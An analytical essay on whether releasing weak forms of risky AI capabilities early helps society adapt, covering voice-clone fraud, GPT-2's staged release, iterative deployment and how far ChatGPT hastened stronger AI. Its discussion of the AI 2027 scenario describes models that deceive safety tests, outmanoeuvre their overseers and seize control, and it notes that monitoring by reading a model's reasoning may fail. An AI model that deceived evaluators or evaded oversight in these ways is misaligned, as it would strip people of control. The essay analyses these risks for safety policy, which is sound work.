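# Whether the early arrival of a risky AI capability in weak form helps society adapt

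## The claim and the five conditions it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep gaining abilities that can do harm, such as imitating a person's voice, writing a scam message tailored to its victim or finding security holes in software. Many of these abilities start out crude and improve over a few years. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether the crude stage helps. The inoculation argument, which takes its name from vaccination, is the claim that meeting a dangerous capability early, in a weak form that can do only limited and recoverable harm, leaves society better prepared for a strong form that could do catastrophic harm. Critics reply that early arrival mostly brings the strong form nearer and gets people used to the risk.

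The argument, in its strongest version, assumes that the strong form is coming whatever any single developer decides. Defences against it take time, because banks have to rewrite procedures, legislatures have to pass laws and ordinary people have to unlearn habits. Few of them start until something has convinced them that the problem is real, and an actual small loss convinces more people than a forecast does. If the weak form causes such a loss early, the work starts sooner and is further along when the strong form arrives. On this view, a developer who withholds the capability until it is strong prevents no harm and deprives society of the chance to practise on the weak form.

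Voice cloning is a small example of the mechanism. Some American and European banks let customers identify themselves by voice over the phone. In February 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox recorded five minutes of his own speech, cloned his voice with a free tool from the company ElevenLabs and used the clone to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. He had to make adjustments first, such as having the clone read a longer text so that the cadence sounded natural, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. Nobody lost money. Privacy advocates soon urged banks to give up voice authentication, according to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023). In July 2025 the head of the AI company OpenAI warned a Federal Reserve event that AI could mimic a voice well enough to get round bank security and move funds,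 according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. If banks used the roughly 29 months between Cox's test and that warning to stop relying on voice identification, the early, crude clone helped them adapt.

### Compared with what

The inoculation argument compares an early, weak arrival with a later, stronger one, not with no arrival at all. The Lloyds test is bad news compared with a world in which nobody ever built a voice cloner, and if a ban on a capability could hold, the argument would give no reason to lift it.

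A little algebra makes the trade clearer. Let *H* be the harm that the strong form would do to a society that had never met the capability, *h* the harm that the weak form does, *a* the cost of adapting, and *r* the share of *H* that early exposure removes. Early exposure is the better course when

*r* × *H* > *h* + *a*.

With invented figures of 1,000 for *H*, 10 for *h* and 20 for *a*, early exposure is worthwhile if it removes more than 3 percent of the later harm. The argument can therefore appeal to people who take catastrophe seriously, because when *H* is enormous, a small *r* justifies a lot of early trouble. But *r* can also be negative if the early version hastens the strong one, or leaves people bored or wrongly confident. Society then suffers *h* and ends up worse off than if it had waited.

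The cost *a* is easy to forget. The blog post *Always Account for Adaptation* gives the example of COVID-19, where the response affected most people's lives more than the disease did, and predicts that much of AI's impact will likewise be adaptation costs. People might go back to paying in cash, or stop believing smartphone footage from strangers. Distrusting such footage would protect them from fakes but also deprive the public of a quick source of evidence about real events.

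### A capability existing, a release, a harm

Discussions of "early arrival" often conflate a capability coming into existence, a developer releasing it and somebody getting hurt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates these events in a chain. A developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. In the paper's example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, which are emails crafted to fool particular people. The initial harm comes when the criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files. The wider impact comes later, when a hostile state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it.

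The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, and outsiders may have no access to them. In internal deployment, a developer's own staff use a system; in public deployment, customers or the general public can use it too. A system can therefore exist long before its public release, though a leak can make it public sooner than the developer intended. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online one week after the company offered it to researchers on request. There can also be a delay between release and harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists some of the delays between a new capability and its economic effects, such as the time firms need to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulators. That argument is about jobs, and the essay handles misuse separately,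 which seems right because a fraudster does not wait for a regulator.

An incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system harms someone. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, by luck or design, did not. Writers use "warning shot" and related terms inconsistently, as AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes, and one definition on its list requires a global catastrophe. Under the much milder definition that fits the inoculation argument, a warning shot is an event that causes limited harm, reveals a larger danger and could prompt action against it. The definition includes "could" because requiring action would make it true by definition that people respond to warning shots.

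Society can learn something at each of these stages, which is a problem for the inoculation argument. Bernardi and colleagues describe how two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to harden infrastructure against cyberattacks before the damage occurred, because they expected AI tools that find software flaws to spread. If advance notice works as well as a small loss, the argument supports publishing information about weak forms but not releasing them. To justify release, its defenders have to show that people act on losses and ignore reports.

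### How a society adapts

Adaptation means changes outside the AI model (defences, laws, institutions, habits) that reduce the harm a given capability does. Bernardi and colleagues contrast it with changes to the model or to who may use it, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. They expect those controls to become less workable as costs fall and more people can build a system. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

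Adaptation can act at several points on the chain. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. In the phishing case, the company hides its staff's contact details and the state threatens prosecution. Defence is meant to make the messages fail once they arrive, through staff training, software that flags suspect emails and a rule that colleagues must approve access to sensitive files. Remedy limits the harm after the thief gets in, for instance because the company had planted false documents among the real ones.

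To choose and maintain such measures, society has to repeat a cycle. It identifies and assesses a risk, finds and weighs possible responses, puts some into practice and checks how well they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep this cycle going. The cycle can stall when knowledge stays with a few experts, when no institution has the money or authority to act, or when countries fail to coordinate. Measures to reduce smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood.

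In these terms, the inoculation argument is that the weak form takes society through the cycle once before the stakes are high. Bernardi and colleagues do not go that far. They allow for adaptation in anticipation of harm as well as after it. They do recommend staged release, in which a company gradually widens access to a system. This is related to iterative deployment, the public release of successively stronger AI systems. They also warn that adaptation should not give developers free rein to take risks. Their definition of adaptation holds fixed which capabilities exist and how they spread, whereas a decision to release early changes both. The framework can therefore describe the benefits early exposure might bring, but any harm from faster AI progress must be estimated separately.

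It is also hard to tell when a society has become "better prepared". In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators of a country's background vulnerability, its capacity to cope immediately after a shock and its longer-term capacity to adapt. When they tried the indicators on Australia using public data, they found things to improve but struggled to say whether the country's resilience was adequate, because there was no agreed baseline.

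### The five conditions

The first condition is that the weak form is visible, meaning that people outside the developer find out the capability exists. This condition fails if the developer uses the early versions only internally, or if there are no early versions. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, from the research group Forethought, describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off very rapid improvement. Forethought worries that this path gets too much attention, partly because technology rarely advances in large jumps. *Always Account for Adaptation* is optimistic on the whole but concedes that adaptation could fail if capabilities are secret, concentrated and sudden. Apollo Research, which studies AI risks, wants developers to share news of "precursory" capabilities, the forerunners of dangerous ones,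 when they first identify them. That would make the weak form visible, at least to whoever receives the news, without a public release.

Second, the harm must be limited and people must recognise it. Early versions can still cause large losses. In 2021, more than a year before the Lloyds test, Forbes reported a $35 million theft in which fraudsters had cloned a company director's voice; the Philadelphia Fed's *AI-Enabled Fraud Is on the Rise* cites the case. People may also fail to recognise the harm, because AI's part in it is often indirect, and they learn nothing about AI from a loss they don't connect with it. Bernardi and colleagues think AI's part is far harder to trace than the causes of climate change or the effects of smoking.

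Third, people have to respond. The record on voices is mixed. TechTarget's *Deepfakes are killing biometric trust* describes organisations that are moving away from treating a voice or face as proof on its own and are combining it with other signals, such as whether the device is trusted. In a 2026 survey of banking executives by the consultancy KPMG, reported in Biometric Update's *AI fraud drives banks toward biometric identity defenses*, 84 percent were raising security spending specifically because of AI, and 72 percent planned to adopt AI-enabled biometrics within three years, which could mean better checks or just more of them. Yet *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, 2026) describes voice authentication as still widespread in finance and public services. The Vietnamese bank VietinBank has even introduced it, saying that nobody can copy a voice exactly, according to Soha's *Tin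 vui cho hàng triệu người dùng của một ngân hàng*. The announcement cites a 2025 decree, so it came well after the Lloyds test. People may also respond badly. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an online forum post, assumes that the default reaction to an alarming event could be good or bad, and recommends working out a good one in advance.

The fourth condition, that the response also works against the strong form, is probably the hardest to satisfy. A bank can remove voice recognition from its phone login and still lose money to a better impostor because, according to TechTarget, attackers often target support staff and manual approvals instead of the biometric check. McConvey reported in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (October 2026) that fraudsters had used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the bank Fideuram. If the fraud was carried out through messages, as the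 headline indicates, a stricter voice login would not have stopped it.

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), takes the point much further. It argues that humanity has already lost once a hostile superintelligence exists, so any warning shot must come from a much weaker system and may well teach the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might conclude that the world needed better pandemic-defence AI and that they should hurry to build it. This objection is persuasive where the strong form of a capability differs in kind from the weak form, but less so where the two differ mainly in scale, as with fraud.

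Finally, the strong form has to come late enough for the response to be in place. Twenty-nine months may be enough time for a bank to change its login but far too little for a treaty. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, the text of a talk on how fast AI might improve, raises the possibility that AI will speed up its own development just as very dangerous capabilities emerge and methods for keeping AI under control stop working. In that case the fourth and fifth conditions would fail together. An early release can itself shorten the interval by drawing money and talent into the field. The pull-forward is how much sooner the strong form arrives because of the early release.

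The argument depends on all five conditions. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding and the five were independent, they would all hold about a third of the time. They are not independent, since very fast progress would threaten visibility, response and timing at once, so the calculation is only a reminder that conditions that are each plausible may still be unlikely to all hold. A condition can also fail partially. For example, a half-hearted response can still leave *r* above zero.

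### What evidence bears on which condition

Judging whether dangerous capabilities show up in weak form requires both reasoning about how they develop and checking what developers' tests found before release. Loss figures and incident reports are relevant to the second condition, but only where somebody traced the loss to AI. The third condition has more evidence: what governments did after accidents with other technologies, how people and companies reacted to deepfakes and misbehaving AI systems, and surveys and experiments on repeated warnings. Economic models of when to act are relevant to the fifth, as are the dates when weak and strong versions of a capability appeared.

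Computer security is the most promising field for the fourth condition, because defenders can compare a repair with the attacks that came after it. But those attacks were survivable, and nobody has yet seen the strong form of a capability that could kill on a large scale. The evidence that today's defences would work against it has to come from analogy.

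## The case for releasing AI in steps

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defends its policy of iterative deployment by saying that releasing AI in steps gives society time to adapt, which is close to the inoculation argument. OpenAI traces the policy to GPT-2, a text-writing model that it announced in February 2019 and at first refused to release in full.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a few tries, the model could produce a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed uses that worried the company, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated phishing. OpenAI published only a much smaller version and promised to discuss the decision again in six months. In August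 2019, MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

In May OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" for its plan to publish larger and larger versions and study the effects in between. The version released in February had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The November version was the full model, released on the 5th according to Synced (2019).

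Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. They showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw none of them writing code for a spam or phishing operation. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that a government or a sophisticated criminal group could have escaped this monitoring. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, still reported no successful misuse by less skilled groups. It also reported that professional threat analysts had seen no discernible change in the operations of skilled groups.

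GPT-2 is an odd founding example for releasing AI in steps, because nobody found any harm from the weak form, so there was no small loss to learn from. People did learn from research, but some of the most useful research did not require a public release of the full model, because OpenAI had given the larger models privately to the partners who did it. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI reported with the final release that the scores rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 and then 6.91 for the two larger ones. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extra training on extremist writing could make GPT-2 generate propaganda for any of four ideologies.

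One of OpenAI's own experiments bears on the fourth condition, that a response to the weak form also works against the strong form. Solaiman and colleagues trained detectors to tell human writing from text produced by each of GPT-2's four sizes. In one set of tests, a detector trained on the smallest model's text was 99.3 percent accurate on that model but only 79.3 percent accurate on the largest, where guessing would score 50 percent. Detectors trained on the largest model also worked well on the smaller ones. For this defence, then, practising on the weak form was a poor substitute for early access to the strong one. Even OpenAI's best detector was only about 95 percent accurate on the full model, and OpenAI had said in August that a usable system would probably need at least 99.9 percent.

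Staged release also proved hard to reverse, and on a small scale it helped bring forward the capability being withheld. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the full model would no longer stop a motivated imitator, because the method and the smaller versions were already public.

### Three accounts of one release

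OpenAI turned the experiment into a general policy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued for deploying less powerful versions first, to minimise situations in which the world has "one shot to get it right". It said it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of deployment, such as helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the upsides.

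Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the caution over GPT-2 to the company's former view that AGI would arrive in a single jump and that the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems as if they were far more powerful. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, disagreed. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He also said that none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden jump. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but said it had led the company to discover iterative deployment.

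The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account. They describe risks such as spam and fake news, neither of which requires a leap to AGI, and the May update says that the purpose of staging was to give people time to assess each model. The dispute matters because the accounts imply different release policies. If GPT-2 was staged release working as intended, a developer should start cautiously and relax as evidence comes in, but if it was a false alarm, a developer should release unless somebody can prove imminent danger. Brundage thought the 2025 essay was setting up that burden of proof, which he called "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

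OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2 in particular, but the kinds of misuse it named in 2019 did arrive with stronger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI-generated scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common they are. These overlap with the misuses OpenAI listed.

### Four arguments for release

OpenAI's statements combine at least four reasons for releasing AI in steps, and these depend on different facts.

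One benefit of releasing AI in steps is that developers discover uses they did not foresee. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it expected the model to lead to writing assistants, better dialogue systems, translation and speech recognition. Within months, a former OpenAI intern had adapted it to complete programmers' code by training it on about two million files. Harmful uses can also surprise developers, and OpenAI wrote in a 2025 essay that real-world use reveals threats and guides the next generation of safeguards. This is a decent argument, but mostly for improving the model. These discoveries help society adapt only if the developer shares them. The developer might also learn much of the same from a release to a limited group of customers.

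The 2023 essay puts more emphasis on time. It says a gradual transition lets people and institutions experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, adjust the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are fairly low. A release lets outsiders start adapting earlier, but how long they have still depends on when the strong form arrives.

The argument about avoiding one large jump supports frequent releases, but not necessarily early ones. Suppose that a company's best model improves by *g* points a month on some scale of capability, and that the company releases a new model every *k* months. Each release is then a jump of *g* × *k* points. If the company holds every model back for *d* months, the public gets the same jumps *d* months later. A delay makes the jumps larger mainly when a company skips several models and then releases the latest. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin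 AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI could keep to that, since some of its systems might differ significantly from earlier ones.

A delay does change the internal-public gap, which is the difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those the public can use. In the same example, the gap is *g* × *d* points. With *g* at 2 and a delay of four months, it is 8 points. If AI then begins to speed up AI research and *g* rises to 10, the same delay leaves the public 40 points behind. The fourth argument for release is that it keeps this gap small, so that outsiders see roughly what the companies see. In his 2026 statement, Altman makes the related point that he would rather see power spread among many people than held by a handful of companies that control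 superintelligence.

### If progress is not continuous

OpenAI is unusually explicit that this case assumes gradual progress. Its 2025 essay says that in a "continuous world", where each system is a moderate improvement on the last, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In a discontinuous world, they could learn much less from the current system. A run of harmless releases would then give people unjustified confidence, and the first harmful release would look beforehand like just another step.

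OpenAI does not extend this assumption to the last stages of AI development. In its 2023 essay, it says that AGI might accelerate its own progress, and it expects the transition to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it starts slowly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes two schools of thought. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies and society has a chance to adapt. In the other, superintelligence develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, and ordinary adaptation and regulation may not be enough. The company thinks that AI at around the level of late 2025 fits the first description. Its own account therefore implies that the case for releasing AI in steps is weakest for the systems that could do the most damage.

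The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now, but in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he worries about "phase changes", when precautions that used to work stop working. He thinks these are likely to come just as failure becomes much more dangerous, because the same growth in capability causes both. This could happen even if capability rises smoothly, and he does not expect AGI to appear overnight. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described a possible example. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, developers monitor some models by reading their written reasoning, which may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down.

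Continuous progress would not by itself show that OpenAI is right to release AI in steps. Mowshowitz argues that the release of ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a rise in use, interest and spending across the industry, and that it would have done so whether or not progress was continuous. Even if every lesson from one model carries over to the next, a release can still do net harm by bringing the next model sooner.

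He concludes that iterative deployment is a good policy only for a developer that uses it partly to work out when to stop. That seems right, but in its 2023 essay OpenAI said only that the balance could shift, not what evidence would show that it had. The company became more specific on 30 November 2026, in Altman and Brockman's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, and that the test at the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports. They framed this as a standard for all the leading developers. Iterative deployment is much easier to defend with such a stopping rule, provided somebody enforces it.

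### The gap between companies and the public

The most careful argument for public release comes from people who want AI development to slow down. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI. In July 2026 it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Around the same time, its blog published *Beware delaying public deployment*, which criticises the common safety procedure of testing a finished model and keeping it from the public until it passes.

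The post describes a loop in which a company uses a new AI internally for AI research, where it helps build a stronger successor, and then releases the successor. If the successor has both the goals and the ability to take over, it does so. Otherwise, the company uses it internally to work on the next model.

A check just before public release will probably fail if the model is already capable of takeover. The model may be able to appear safe in tests or outmanoeuvre the people who decide about its release. Competition will also push the company to release something so useful, and a rival might steal it anyway. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research inside its company in late 2027 and builds a successor, Agent-5, which gets goals of its own from that research. By that December the leaders of the company and the government are deferring to Agent-5. The killing comes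 only in 2030, after the public release and years after the last useful moment to intervene. The post applies the same reasoning to an AI that serves a small group of people who want to seize power.

Meanwhile, the post argues, holding back the public version gives society less chance to understand the technology and react to it, and keeps the strongest tools in few hands. It also prevents outside safety researchers from studying the best models or using them in their work. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, while the public uses models that are months behind, and this contributes to the failure to act. The post therefore recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. A footnote adds that companies whose models can nearly automate AI research should release them to the public before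 using them for that research.

The author concedes that delay probably reduces catastrophic misuse in the short term, once models become capable of contributing to it. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because a wider release also equips more defenders. In the long run delay is "likely but not conclusively" bad. If misuse were the only concern, it might even be best to keep public models far behind the best ones, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. But that would be expensive and take great discipline, and society would be less ready if public models ever did jump in capability. The answer may also vary by threat. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in computer security, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions with less harm to defenders.

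The author also concedes that once a model is public, competitors can use it to automate their own research or train their models on its outputs. This brings stronger AI sooner and shrinks the leader's lead. The author calls this "plausibly the biggest downside" but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. The post doesn't support that guess, and much of the disagreement about early release depends on whether it is right.

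The post's examples of delay include Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had used internally since 24 February 2026 without releasing it publicly, and two models that the US government had restricted, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both restrictions turned out to be short. The government limited Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and lifted the limits on 30 June after the problem was fixed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77*. A delay of a few weeks to repair a known flaw is easier to justify than an open-ended one, and it adds little to the gap unless progress is extremely fast.

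Anthropic later added a short delay to internal use as well. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, which is the stage discussed in the post.

The argument is persuasive about where the danger arises, but less so about why a full public release is necessary. The author guesses that sharing a model only with selected outsiders would miss most of the benefits. The GPT-2 partnerships suggest that selected outsiders can discover quite a lot, though the partnerships did less to raise public awareness. Reports on internal models, such as those Apollo Research has proposed, might partly close that gap.

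### The seller's interest and the state of the defences

OpenAI sells access to the systems that it says society needs to experience. Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neural science, told Nolan that the 2025 essay was "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without proper testing. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. More mildly, Mowshowitz considers iterative deployment "primarily a business case", which the safety case currently happens to support.

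OpenAI's commercial interest in releasing AI in steps does not make its argument for doing so false, and the AI Futures Project, which has no model to sell, reaches a similar conclusion. But if safety and sales favor the same policy only by coincidence, they could later favor different ones, and outsiders should watch what the company does then. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 did real harm to its competitive position.

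Altman has also defended wide access for reasons unrelated to adaptation. In October 2026 he said that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because AI's benefits far outweigh them (Revell 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*). He called catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control unacceptable (UNIAN, *Глава OpenAI розповів, чим світу доведеться пожертвувати заради переваг ШІ*). In the notation used earlier, he accepts *h* but not *H*. He accepts *h* because of AI's benefits, so someone could agree with him while believing that small harms teach society nothing.

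Society may not be using this time well. Bengio and colleagues find efforts to build resilience uneven and largely untested. They list many possible measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups to rebuild systems after a cyberattack, but their examples come from risks that did not involve AI, and they found little evidence about how well such measures work against AI. Developers bear only part of the harm their systems might do, so they have limited reason to pay for defences. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience, but most of the sums Bengio and colleagues cite are far smaller. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, offered up to £4 million in total for projects to protect societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024.

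This shows that more than three years of public access to ChatGPT had not produced a body of tested defences, but it does not show that the defences fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, is somewhat more hopeful. It says that case studies of AI incidents and continuing research have improved understanding of how to respond, and it expects work on the cyberthreats that followed Claude Mythos to help prepare for the next generation of such threats. It also warns that preparing for unknown future incidents is difficult.

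## Whether early release also brings the strong version forward

People who argue for releasing AI in steps mostly assume that the strong form will arrive on the same date either way. Critics object that an early release brings that date forward, because competitors learn what is possible, investors put in more money and researchers get a better tool for building the next system. If they are right, society starts preparing sooner but also has to finish sooner, and may end up less prepared than if the release had come later.

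### The trade-off

Suppose the weak form appears *D* months earlier than it otherwise would, and this brings the strong form forward by *x* × *D* months. Then *x* is the share of the head start that is lost because the strong form also arrives earlier. Suppose also that society prepares at a rate *b* before the weak form is visible, because some people act on forecasts, and at a rate *a* + *b* afterwards.

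Early release adds (1 − *x*)*D* months in which people can see the weak form and the strong form has not yet arrived, and each of these months is worth an extra *a*. But the strong form also comes *xD* months sooner, which costs *b* for each month lost. The net change in preparation is

*a*(1 − *x*)*D* − *b* × *x* × *D*,

which is positive only if *x* < *a*/(*a* + *b*).

For example, if *D* is 12 months, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5 (all invented figures), the threshold is two thirds. If *x* is 0.5, society gains 6 units of preparation from the longer warning and loses 3 from the earlier deadline, a net gain of 3. If *x* is 0.75, it gains 3 and loses 4.5, a net loss of 1.5, despite having three more months to study the weak form.

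*D* drops out of the condition, so whether the trade is good depends on *x* and the ratio of *a* to *b*. An earlier release only increases the size of the gain or loss. Anyone who thinks that nobody prepares before seeing a weak form will set *b* near zero, and then almost any *x* below 1 is acceptable.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) gives reasons to set *b* higher. A year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and people need to use only a tiny part of them well. Countries that cannot cooperate now may be able to later, and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020. She also criticises the habit of treating any temporary delay as worthless.

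The formula is crude. It holds *a* constant, although people might get bored with the weak form, and it gives a month of early preparation the same weight as a month just before the strong form arrives. It also leaves out how many companies are racing by then.

### What ChatGPT set off

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is the obvious case to examine. Much of what it could do was not new, since a few days earlier OpenAI had given developers a related model, text-davinci-003, which one user found roughly as good. ChatGPT offered this ability in a free chat window, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, according to a Reuters report quoted in the replies to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

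Rivals responded quickly. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Google had created a fast-track "green lane" through its safety and ethics reviews to release products sooner. CSET thought this looked very like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. CSET contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable.

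This is good evidence that ChatGPT made Google release products faster, but weaker evidence that it brought the strong form closer. Google had described a large conversational model called LaMDA in January 2022 but kept it from the public. Releasing such a model sooner narrows the gap between what companies have internally and what the public can use, but it doesn't improve the best model. The strong form would arrive sooner only if the reaction to ChatGPT also changed what companies built next, most likely by bringing in more money.

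### Two estimates of the acceleration

Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka tried to estimate the size of this effect in early 2023. Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he defended the work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He argued that other people would have adopted the method once it mattered commercially. His "wild guess" was that his work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

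Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was unconvinced. He replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

Christiano at first thought the figure unreasonable because GPT-3, Google's decisions and OpenAI's existence had also affected investment. If each cause got credit on that scale, the total would be many times the variation to be explained. Another commenter pointed out that credit can legitimately add up to more than the whole. For example, if neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, each is responsible for the whole company.

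The two came closer once they agreed on what to count. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent. A third commenter thought this total was too high, which would make ChatGPT's share larger. Christiano accepted the percentage and guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He guessed one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole.

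Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. He thought this money would go more directly into building AGI than most spending on AI does, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race. After the UBS figures came out, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

Neither of them calculated *x*, which also requires *D*, the time by which ChatGPT advanced public awareness. Christiano thought that people were underestimating language models and would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which happened on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If *D* is 15 weeks, *x* is between 0.07 and 0.27 using Christiano's guess, and between 0.53 and 1.07 using Habryka's original guess. With the invented threshold of two thirds, release looks beneficial across all of Christiano's range but only in the lower part of Habryka's. If the public would otherwise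 have stayed unaware for a year, however, *x* is at most 0.08 using Christiano's guess and 0.31 using Habryka's.

Much of the disagreement about pull-forward is therefore about what would have happened without the release. Habryka noted that no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF, apart from Anthropic, which employed many former OpenAI staff. Christiano replied that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have built something equally good without his research. Grace argues that valuable inventions don't always come quickly, since Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. GPT-4 was only weeks away, which favours a short *D*. But if OpenAI had offered it only to developers, the public might have paid it as little attention as text-davinci-003.

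Christiano's defence of his research also makes the release of ChatGPT look more important. He attributed ChatGPT's impact mainly to its conversational design, easy access and how little people had appreciated earlier progress. He thought it was reasonable to call the release "a really destructive decision", though he would not count it as $10 billion of investment that would never otherwise have happened.

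Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the lost weeks. He expected Google and Microsoft to be less careful than the existing AGI developers and thought their involvement would make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that large firms often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that disruptive products might make the public more willing to support regulation. In the year after ChatGPT's release, governments set up AI safety institutes, and the British government held an international summit that produced a non-binding declaration. So the attention that raised *x* probably raised *a* as well, and it would be hard to design a release that alarmed legislators without also attracting investors.

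### The earlier case of GPT-3

A second rough estimate comes from the case of GPT-3. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of nine such models by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found that Google's sister company DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. The study's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on large language models at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. It also estimated that GPT-3 appeared 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, with an interval of 5 to 17 months.

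Dividing six by 11 gives an *x* of about 0.55, but the intervals allow anything from almost no pull-forward to more than the whole head start. The result also measures how much the followers sped up, and a follower can speed up a great deal without reaching the strong form before the leader. DeepMind had already begun the work, though Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher there, told the project that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

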